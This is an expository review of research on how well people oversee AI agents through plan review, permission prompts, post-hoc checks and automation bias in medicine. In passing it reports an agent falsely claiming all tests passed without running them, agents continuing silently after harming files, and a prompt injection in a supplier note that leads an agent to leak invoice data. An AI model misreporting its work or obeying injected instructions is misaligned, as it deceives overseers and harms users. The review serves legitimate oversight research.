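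Of these experiments, the one in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to professional plan review. The participants were 13 people at an industrial research laboratory who all used language models at least daily. They were fairly sceptical as a group, rating their trust in the models' output at 3.6 out of 7 and their habit of verifying it at 5.3. Each person received eight questions, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average, along with plans that could contain errors. They had to repair the plans and find the right answers.

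Unlike the crowd workers, these participants knew that repairing the plan was their job, and they could run a single step and check its output before going on. Ten of the 13 inspected and cleaned up the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. They examined intermediate results carefully at first, but later in the session they accepted results that looked plausible. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, and the sessions were long, at 70 to 171 minutes. Someone who reviews plans all day would have at least as much reason to tire.

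Better editing tools didn't solve the problem. Participants produced slightly better plans with the basic version of the system than with the advanced one, which let them send comments on a selected part of the plan, or merge and split steps with the AI's help. The summary of the study doesn't give what share of the errors participants caught, so we don't know how much better they were than crowd workers at finding them. More checking wouldn't necessarily catch more errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

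Once an error is found, someone also has to repair it. In a separate test without human participants, He, Kim and colleagues introduced known errors into correct plans and gave an AI planner written instructions that described the repair. On maths problems, 84% of the repaired plans led to the right answer when the planner rewrote the whole plan, compared with 55% when it saw and rewrote only the selected part. Even a reviewer who has found an error and described it correctly should therefore read the new version.

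### Which findings should survive better models

The 2025 experiment used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so its error rates are now mainly of historical interest. A current agent would normally make both currency transactions, however the plan grouped them, and would be much more likely to notice that an itinerary didn't fit the request. The later experiments mostly used GPT-4o, which is also out of date.

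The tendency to trust a well-written plan should last longer, because it depends on the reader. Newer models write plans that look at least as clear and complete as older models' plans. If right and wrong plans read equally well, reviewers can't tell them apart by their style. A reviewer who has seen fifty good plans in a row also has less reason to look for a fault in the next one.

Better models also weaken the case for routinely editing plans, because fewer of their plans are flawed. Suppose that editing fixes about 12 in 100 flawed plans, as it did on the currency task, and ruins 8 or 9 in 100 good ones, the average loss on the alarm and flight tasks. Editing then increases the number of correct results only if more than about four in ten plans are flawed. These rates won't apply to an accountant working with a modern agent, who would presumably find more faults and do less damage. But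 whatever the rates are, the rarer flawed plans become, the less reason there is to edit a plan without a definite objection to it.

The faults that remain will probably be less technical. An agent that knows its own tools won't write a step it can't perform, but it can still lack a fact about the company. A better agent might look up the payment terms in the supplier contracts and get the invoice run right without help. But if a supplier agreed to sixty days over the phone and nobody wrote it down, even an excellent agent will get the due date wrong, and the plan will look sensible to everyone except the person who took the call.

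## How well do people judge steps one at a time?

Some dangers are easier to see in a single step than in a plan. A command to delete a production database explicitly says so, and a reviewer can refuse it without knowing details such as a supplier's payment terms. Anthropic tested whether people stop such commands and published the result in its August 2026 announcement. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

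Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers would have added very little to the automated check. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that they approved, and they refused only six that auto mode allowed. If they had reviewed every command auto mode allowed and made the same decisions, the number of commands stopped would have risen from 937 to 943.

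People also did worse later in a session. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one planted command, so these figures compare people who met it early with people who met it late. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided when the command would appear, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been people who click through prompts faster anyway.

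### Would people do better on their own projects?

With more than a thousand testers, the main worry about the 13.6% figure is the test setting rather than chance. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't affect their own files or their employer's.

Researchers who study security warnings have met this problem before. *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), by the University of British Columbia security research group LERSSE, describes participants who behaved very differently in the laboratory from how they said they would on their own computers, which they attributed to the safety of the laboratory. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports that 80% of the Firefox users in the same study clicked through a warning about an insecure bank website. Firefox users in general clicked through a similar warning, with newer wording, only 33% of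 the time. If the gap is similar for permission prompts, the testers' result makes working developers look much worse than they are.

Other features of the design probably made the testers more careful than usual. They knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which real ones often aren't. It's hard to say which influence was stronger.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. So people do approve harmful actions outside experiments. The comparison between the two modes is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to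 production systems. The sessions with manual approval may therefore have involved higher-stakes work.

The company had a product change to justify, and the study presumably planted the kind of destructive and irreversible actions that auto mode is designed to block. A different set of commands might have narrowed the gap, but only a very different set would have raised the 13.6% catch rate high enough to rely on.

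### Why a reviewer who never reads can look accurate

Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands each side stopped, but not how many harmless ones each side refused in the same test, which makes the results hard to interpret. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If they had also refused 13.6% of the harmless ones, their refusals would show no ability to tell the two apart.

When errors are rare, overall accuracy doesn't show how well a reviewer catches them. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20,000 times and one step in 200 is dangerous. A reviewer who approves everything lets through all 100 dangerous requests along with the 19,900 safe ones, yet is right 99.5% of the time. The table compares this reviewer with three other hypothetical ones.

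| Reviewer | Dangerous requests stopped | Safe requests refused | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 19,900 | 99.5% |
| Stops 14% of the dangerous requests and refuses no safe ones | 14 of 100 | 0 of 19,900 | 99.6% |
| Stops 90% of the dangerous requests and refuses 2% of the safe ones | 90 of 100 | 398 of 19,900 | 98.0% |
| Refuses everything | 100 of 100 | 19,900 of 19,900 | 0.5% |

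The person who stops 90 dangerous actions has lower accuracy than the one who never reads a prompt. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, but the agent never does any work. A useful report therefore gives both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones, so their catch rate was 45% and their false-alarm rate was 8.3%.

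At these rates, people reviewing the 20,000 requests would stop 45 dangerous actions and refuse about 1,660 safe ones, or 37 false alarms for every dangerous action stopped. Only 91% of their decisions would be right, well below what they would get by approving everything. People who find that their refusals mostly delay harmless work will start to approve more, and will then miss more of the dangerous requests.

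Hossain and colleagues similarly warn that half of the requests in their study were violations, which are much rarer in practice. In Yan's simulated day, where seven of 18 actions went beyond the task, people who decided on every action stopped about 60% of the excessive ones. Anthropic's testers, who had one bad command in a whole session, stopped it 14% of the time. The three results are consistent with the idea that people catch a smaller share of bad actions when those actions are rarer. But the studies used different people, tasks and kinds of danger, and none varied how often the bad requests came up.

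Auto mode has a separate estimated false-alarm rate of 0.4%, based on Anthropic employees' sessions. But there seems to be no such estimate for people, because a developer may have a good reason to refuse a harmless command.

### Why people stop reading prompts

The testers missed about 83% of the planted commands even early in a session, so tiredness that built up during the study can't be the main cause. They may have already formed the habit of approving in other work.

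Habituation can begin very quickly. When people first see something, the brain forms a model of it and compares later sights with that model. If they match, the brain's response automatically weakens. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings and found that visual processing dropped sharply at the second exposure. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of the field, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Some of this drop is harmless, because people don't need 15 seconds to reread a message they know. Habituation becomes dangerous when a message looks the same but its content has changed.

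Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured how habituation affects decisions over three weeks. Every weekday, 102 students installed three apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The students had instructions to reject any app that asked for one of four things, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had passed a quiz on the list. At first they rejected 87% of these apps. Among students whose warning always looked the same, the rate had dropped to 55% by the end.

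For the other students, the warning's appearance kept changing, and they still rejected 76%. Both groups had the same opportunity to learn that the risky apps did them no harm, so at least part of the fall must have come from the warning looking the same each time. People also recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day and should have refused about a third of them. A developer who approves every command by hand can see many times that number, with hardly any that should be refused. An older experiment that Vance and colleagues review is even closer to Anthropic's design. The researchers showed people a dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed its contents, and only 14% noticed immediately.

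Approval fatigue is related to habituation, but it comes from the effort of deciding repeatedly. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that paying attention to each request and approving it by hand "really is exhausting". Another complained about having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Changing the look of a prompt may help with habituation, but a tired reviewer needs fewer decisions. The decline from 17% to 5% could reflect habituation or fatigue, and each probably makes the other worse.

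People also learn how often a warning is right. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings from ordinary use in May and June 2013. Warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites were almost never false alarms, and users clicked through only 9% to 23% of them. Warnings about a site's security certificate often came from a harmless mistake by the site's owner. Chrome users clicked through 70% of those, and they were quickest with the most common type, typically taking less than two seconds. Firefox users clicked through less than half as often, so a warning's design matters too. Users heeded most of the warnings that were nearly always right. An agent's permission prompts are more like the certificate warnings, because they are nearly always about something harmless.

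More prompts can therefore mean less safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In its model, each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention, and the safest policy is to send only some of the actions. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many prompts are too many for real reviewers.

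### More approvals and fewer comments

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline among people doing real work, though these people were reviewing finished code. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, an agent can propose a change, called a pull request. A reviewer then approves it, asks for changes or only comments. The researchers followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, with 11,429 reviews in all over about seven months in 2025.

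Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict, not rejections. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in them fell by 28%, from about 18.6 to 13.5.

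One explanation is that reviewers learned, correctly, to trust the agents more. The agents received updates during the year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The typical pull request didn't get smaller either. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which seems to count against better code as the cause. However, reviewers gain experience as time passes, and the two effects are hard to separate when the median reviewer has only 17 reviews. Reviewers would also need experience with an agent to learn that it deserved more trust.

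Growing workload is another possible explanation. The median time between a pull request's arrival and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, as it would if reviewers had a backlog. But that time is mostly waiting, and reviews that took longer were not reliably more likely to end in approval.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Reviewers whose approval rate stayed steady commented about as much as before. They argue that people who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely.

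But reviewers often comment because they object to something. If the code improved, they would have fewer objections, so approvals would rise and comments would fall even if everyone read every line. The study shows that people's behaviour changed, but not whether they missed more defects. Testing that would require planting defects in the code and counting how many the reviewers stopped, as Anthropic did with commands.

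### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Reviewers can only catch a problem if the approval prompt shows it. The commands Anthropic planted were obviously dangerous, so its experiment mostly tested whether reviewers were paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, including many where paying attention would not have been enough to catch the problem.

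The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from public discussions of software faults on GitHub. In 158 of them, someone suffered confirmed harm; the rest demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. The researchers judged that user review contributed to the problem in 105 cases, mostly through auto-approval but also through prompts that gave people too little information.

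In one of the paper's examples, a user asks OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace a single word in a file. The permission prompt shows a dense shell script that checks whether the file exists, replaces the word and then searches for the result. A user who can't read the script can't tell that it changes only one word. The prompt also has an option to stop asking about the script's editing command, which would approve later edits that the user hasn't seen.

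Short commands, such as one that runs a setup script, can be just as uninformative, because their effects depend on files that the prompt doesn't show. The agent often can't warn the user either. In 68% of the harmful cases where its reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, though these cases come from public reports and may not be typical. Uninformative prompts are common, since most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

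Sometimes a step is dangerous only because of what happened earlier. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and a few steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so to catch the problem, a reviewer would have to remember the restriction and know where the file's contents came from.

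Another group of 20 people in the experiment saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a log of the earlier steps. They approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, compared with 55% for the group that saw the conventional prompt, so missing information probably explains a good part of the failures. They took a median of 39 seconds per decision instead of 16, and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests.

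## Can review after the work is done make up for a missed error?

A person who missed an error in the plan and in the permission prompts can still catch it in the finished work by opening the files, running the code or comparing the payments with the contracts. Reviewing finished work is one of the four forms of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues found among developers. But in experiments with finished work, people missed roughly 35% to 70% of the errors, depending on the study and on what they were shown. Some errors can't be undone by the time anyone finds them.

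### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people with at least basic Python skills did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In each task the agent wrote one function. Participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent about it. They also had to run ready-made checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect that the checks did not catch.

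Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a usable result, or 39%. The rate varied a lot between the six defects, so the average depends on which ones were chosen. Nine of 12 people corrected a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 corrected a timetable function that merged two classes when one started just as the other ended.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the required checks, but the extra work often could not have exposed the defect.

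| How the review went | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Examined a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Found and fixed the defect by examining the relevant risk | 26 |
| Found and fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

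The billing function treated a refund like a cancelled charge and left it out of the total. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a €50 charge followed by a €50 refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the function returns 50. But a reviewer has to think about refunds before they can come up with that test. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, so nobody independently considered what might be wrong.

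### Feeling thorough and finding errors

Participants were usually confident in the code even when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failed cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, but their confidence hardly changed. One participant said the feedback made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Few people at work get such prompt feedback on the errors they missed, so 28% may be closer to the rate in everyday review.

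People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost one point higher out of five on the task where they caught the defect. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than people who gave themselves low ones. A reviewer who notices that they have checked less than usual should probably look again, but a manager learns little from hearing that one colleague feels more thorough than another.

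Successful reviews averaged 10.8 minutes, and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code. People also spent a larger share of the successful reviews not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged reviewers by their on-screen activity could easily rate the unsuccessful ones higher.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Someone who delegates to agents every day may know the tool well but not know which requirement to test.

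Programmers also misjudge smaller pieces of AI output. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code stating what should be true at a given point in a program. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy but incorrect ones with only 49%, about what they would get by guessing. They were about equally confident in both cases, and plain-language explanations did not help overall.

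### A visible failure may make people careful only briefly

*Looks Fine to Me* interviewed 12 regular users of AI before its programming experiment. One had received a reference to an article that didn't exist, and said the discovery "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some idea of how long such an effect lasts.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when the agent produced one correct function in between. The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from just six, and the tasks differed in difficulty. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the task, but they call the evidence only suggestive. Overall, people did no better after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%).

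If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone reviewing a good agent, because a better agent's errors are more likely to come after a long run of correct results.

### Long traces and shorter displays

Much office work has no tests to run, so a reviewer may have to rely on the agent's trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this with a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study's aquarium task, the agent guessed a ticket price, and only half of the participants affected noticed.

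Participants in that study found the traces long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. One person ordering food believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. Another noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but said they were "just gonna trust it".

The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer briefly, with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. Participants used these displays to judge finished answers and could still open the full trace.

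| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification display looks best, but its questions may have been easier, since each display had its own three questions. The figures for wrong answers are also based on only about two dozen judgements per display. For some questions, the researchers counted "insufficient information" as a right response.

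The interface in the last study combined the specification display with the trace, so clicking a requirement or assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

Accuracy was 77% with the new interface (37 of 48 judgements correct) and 73% with the ordinary trace (35 of 48). The published averages imply that people recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the two additional correct judgements with the new interface were both about answers that were right.

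It seemed to help participants catch errors sooner, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, though with so few people the difference could be chance. It also raised average confidence among those who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

The ticks may be part of the reason. The display showed a green tick whenever the agent's own trace indicated that it had met a requirement, even if the trace was wrong. The researchers suspect that these ticks added to people's confidence. They also point out that participants could use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have made the two interfaces look more alike than they would in a hurried office.

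### A diagram of the finished work

A different display gave better results. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a finished run into a diagram. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file, and the lines show where its data goes next. The reviewer can open a box to see its inputs and outputs.

Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished office tasks, sometimes with the diagram and sometimes with only the chat, the list of completed steps and the result. They recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with the diagram, compared with 78% without it, and correctly answered 82% of questions about the process, compared with 57% without it. In 15 of 23 reviews with the diagram (65%), they correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task, compared with 7 of 23 without it (30%). Four of the eight additional correct judgements came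 from one task.

| Task | Error | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | The agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sorting news articles | The request mixed up which articles to post and which to file | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Organizing a list of books | The request left out a separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
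| Recording customer reviews | The agent added old reviews as well as new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The diagram helped most when the error changed the diagram's shape. In the news task, the lines led to the wrong destinations. In the book task, a branch was missing, and one participant noticed that "there should be a third branch". The error with the customer reviews also appeared in the diagram as a missing connection between two steps, but most people overlooked it.

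For the job applicants, the agent had the right steps in the right order but made a mistake within one of them. The invoice error is similar, because a diagram would show the search for overdue invoices in the right place.

People did best when they compared sources, such as the request with the output, or the output with the result of rerunning one step. They were right in 17 of the 23 reviews where they did this. Those who looked only at the output were right in one of ten, and the two who looked only at the diagram were both wrong. Participants chose their own methods, so the careful ones may simply have been more likely to compare sources.

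Another problem with the study is that every run contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Many people's explanations pointed to the specific part of the diagram that revealed the error, which suggests that the diagram did more than make them suspicious. But we can't tell how many good runs it would have led them to reject, and a reviewer also has to accept good work.

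### Why a sensible process passes for a correct result

In all three papers, people treated signs that the agent had done the right kind of work as proof that the result was correct. When participants in the display study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". In *Looks Fine to Me*, a participant assumed the code was right because the checks had passed. A participant in the study by Wu and colleagues saw three applications and three rows in the finished spreadsheet, and concluded that the screening had worked.

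Looking at the process can help. One person judging web answers correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked a condition in the question. But a list of steps can show that the agent looked up an aquarium's prices without showing that it guessed one of them. The more closely the list matches what the reviewer would have done, the less reason they have to open the step where the agent guessed.

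Other experiments suggest that an AI's reasoning can persuade people to accept wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates AI answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for them to check. Their accuracy figures imply that people who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. People who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 75% and about 58%. Showing the model's full reasoning instead raised acceptance of right answers by a similar amount, but raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about two points, so the evidence that full reasoning does harm is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Each group had only 25 people.

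*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes a situation closer to the finance manager's. Participants knew that the AI lacked important information, but seeing its reasoning still raised their agreement with it from 77% to almost 82%. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning contained errors.

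Reviewers who read only the agent's closing message have even less to go on. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the logged actions in thousands of real coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. Leaving out most actions is reasonable, because a typical session had 59 and a full list would be too long to be a useful summary. But some messages also described things that hadn't happened. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. The researchers couldn't estimate how common such claims are, because the AI model they used to check them often disagreed with a human reader.

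They also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its closing message tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. The measure is crude because it compares only types of action, such as reading and writing, and a typical message contained just four claims. Still, an agent's report may match the approved plan because the agent just described the plan again. It is safer for a manager to check the report against the log, the changed files and the bank statement.

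### Errors that nobody can undo afterwards

Even a perfect reviewer can't repair every error. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated environments, including phone support, banking and personal apps, and looked for a permitted sequence of actions that would fix each one. It demonstrated a fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and left the other 57 unresolved. The researchers chose the errors for variety, so the proportions don't show how often agents make irreversible mistakes at work.

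The researchers also examined how long an error remained repairable in 30 runs. In nine, they could identify the exact moment when repair became impossible, and each time it was the mistaken action itself. Any review after that action, however soon, would have been too late to fix the error. In 14 other runs, the error was still fixable at the end.

Finding a fixable error doesn't guarantee that the agent will fix it. Dokme and colleagues had 12 models continue from the point just after an error. Even with repair instructions, the best model corrected the error and properly finished the task in only 54% of the phone, banking and similar cases with a known fix. In the personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, and some of those runs still had a duplicate payment. A reviewer who sends work back should therefore check separately whether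 the agent fixed the error and whether it finished the job.

Errors in software are relatively easy to undo, because developers usually keep earlier versions of their code. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 0.3% of actions matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The list wouldn't cover every harmful action, but most file edits are easier to reverse than a bank transfer or a sent email.

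In the invoice case, the manager has longer to catch one error than the other. The company can still pay the fourteen-day supplier after a review, although the payment will be even later. But it has already paid the sixty-day supplier, and the manager can only ask for the money back. If the review shows how the agent defined "overdue", the manager can at least correct the definition before next month's run.

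## How strong is automation bias in medicine, law and other professions?

Most of the people who missed errors in the experiments so far were crowd workers, students or programmers. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, suggests that doctors and lawyers are also susceptible to bad advice from a machine, even though they have years of training and answer personally for their mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. They also concluded that practice doesn't eliminate complacency.

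They traced both problems to attention. In the classic experiments, people missed many failures of an automated system when they had other tasks, but caught nearly all of them when watching it was their only task. People can also look at contradictory information without taking it in. Most of this research concerned cockpits and control rooms, but newer studies have tested professionals who use AI.

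### Doctors who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

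That figure averages over all six cases, although only three had wrong recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with wrong recommendations was about 28 points. But nobody in the trial worked without AI, so part of the gap comes from the help the second group got from correct recommendations. The trial can't show how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with none.

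*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a Spanish simulation in which 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses on the screen. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The assistant therefore accounts for at most 17 percentage points of the error, and the difference could be due to chance. Studies that only count how often people agree with wrong advice will overstate the AI's effect, because people would have made many of those errors alone.

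Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their answers (up to three) in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The comparison favours the assistant somewhat, because the cases were unusually hard and the doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Beginners, experts and the errors they miss

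Radiology has the most detailed evidence on how much expertise protects people from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that was supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

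*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine people who looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows the results of both studies at three levels of experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans called unremarkable, without AI | Same scans, with a false AI finding |
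|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience reduced the effect in both studies and seems to have removed it on the brain scans, though each brain-scan percentage is based on only 30 readings. The mammogram figures look worse partly because they too compare wrong advice with right advice, since everyone had a suggestion for every image. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, also points out that the AI system in the mammogram study was simulated. A hospital would probably soon stop using a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. It is unclear which way this biases the result, since people get less practice at disagreeing with a system that is rarely wrong.

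The brain scans may have been easier for experts because the AI's errors were false alarms. An experienced reader can look at the spot the AI marked and see that it is a normal variation, but when the AI misses something, there is no mark to check.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the same mammograms twice, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. Of the 60 cases in the final analysis, 14 were cancers that the system had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This is the clearest evidence of harm to experts, because it compares them with their own unaided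 work.

With AI, the same readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without it. They may have relied on the suspicion score shown beside each mark rather than judged for themselves that the AI was wrong. In a published example, the scores for a healthy breast were only 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers flagged that breast without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

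The eye-tracking data partly support Parasuraman and Manzey. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. But these changes were tiny compared with the fall in sensitivity, so many readers presumably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the system hadn't marked it. In a study from Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

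### Treatment plans for real patients

Radiotherapy resembles plan approval more closely than diagnosis does. Before treatment, staff outline the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan, add a safety margin around the target, and work out beams that give the target enough radiation while sparing the organs. A doctor then approves the whole plan. Software can now do most of the planning, but it follows a fixed sequence rather than choosing its own actions as an agent does.

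McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, had doctors in Toronto choose between an AI-made plan and a human-made plan for the same prostate cancer patient, without telling them which was which. For 50 patients who had already been treated, the doctors chose the AI's plan 83% of the time. For 50 new patients, who would receive the chosen plan, they chose the AI's plan 61% of the time. The share of AI plans they considered acceptable fell much less, from 92% to 86%.

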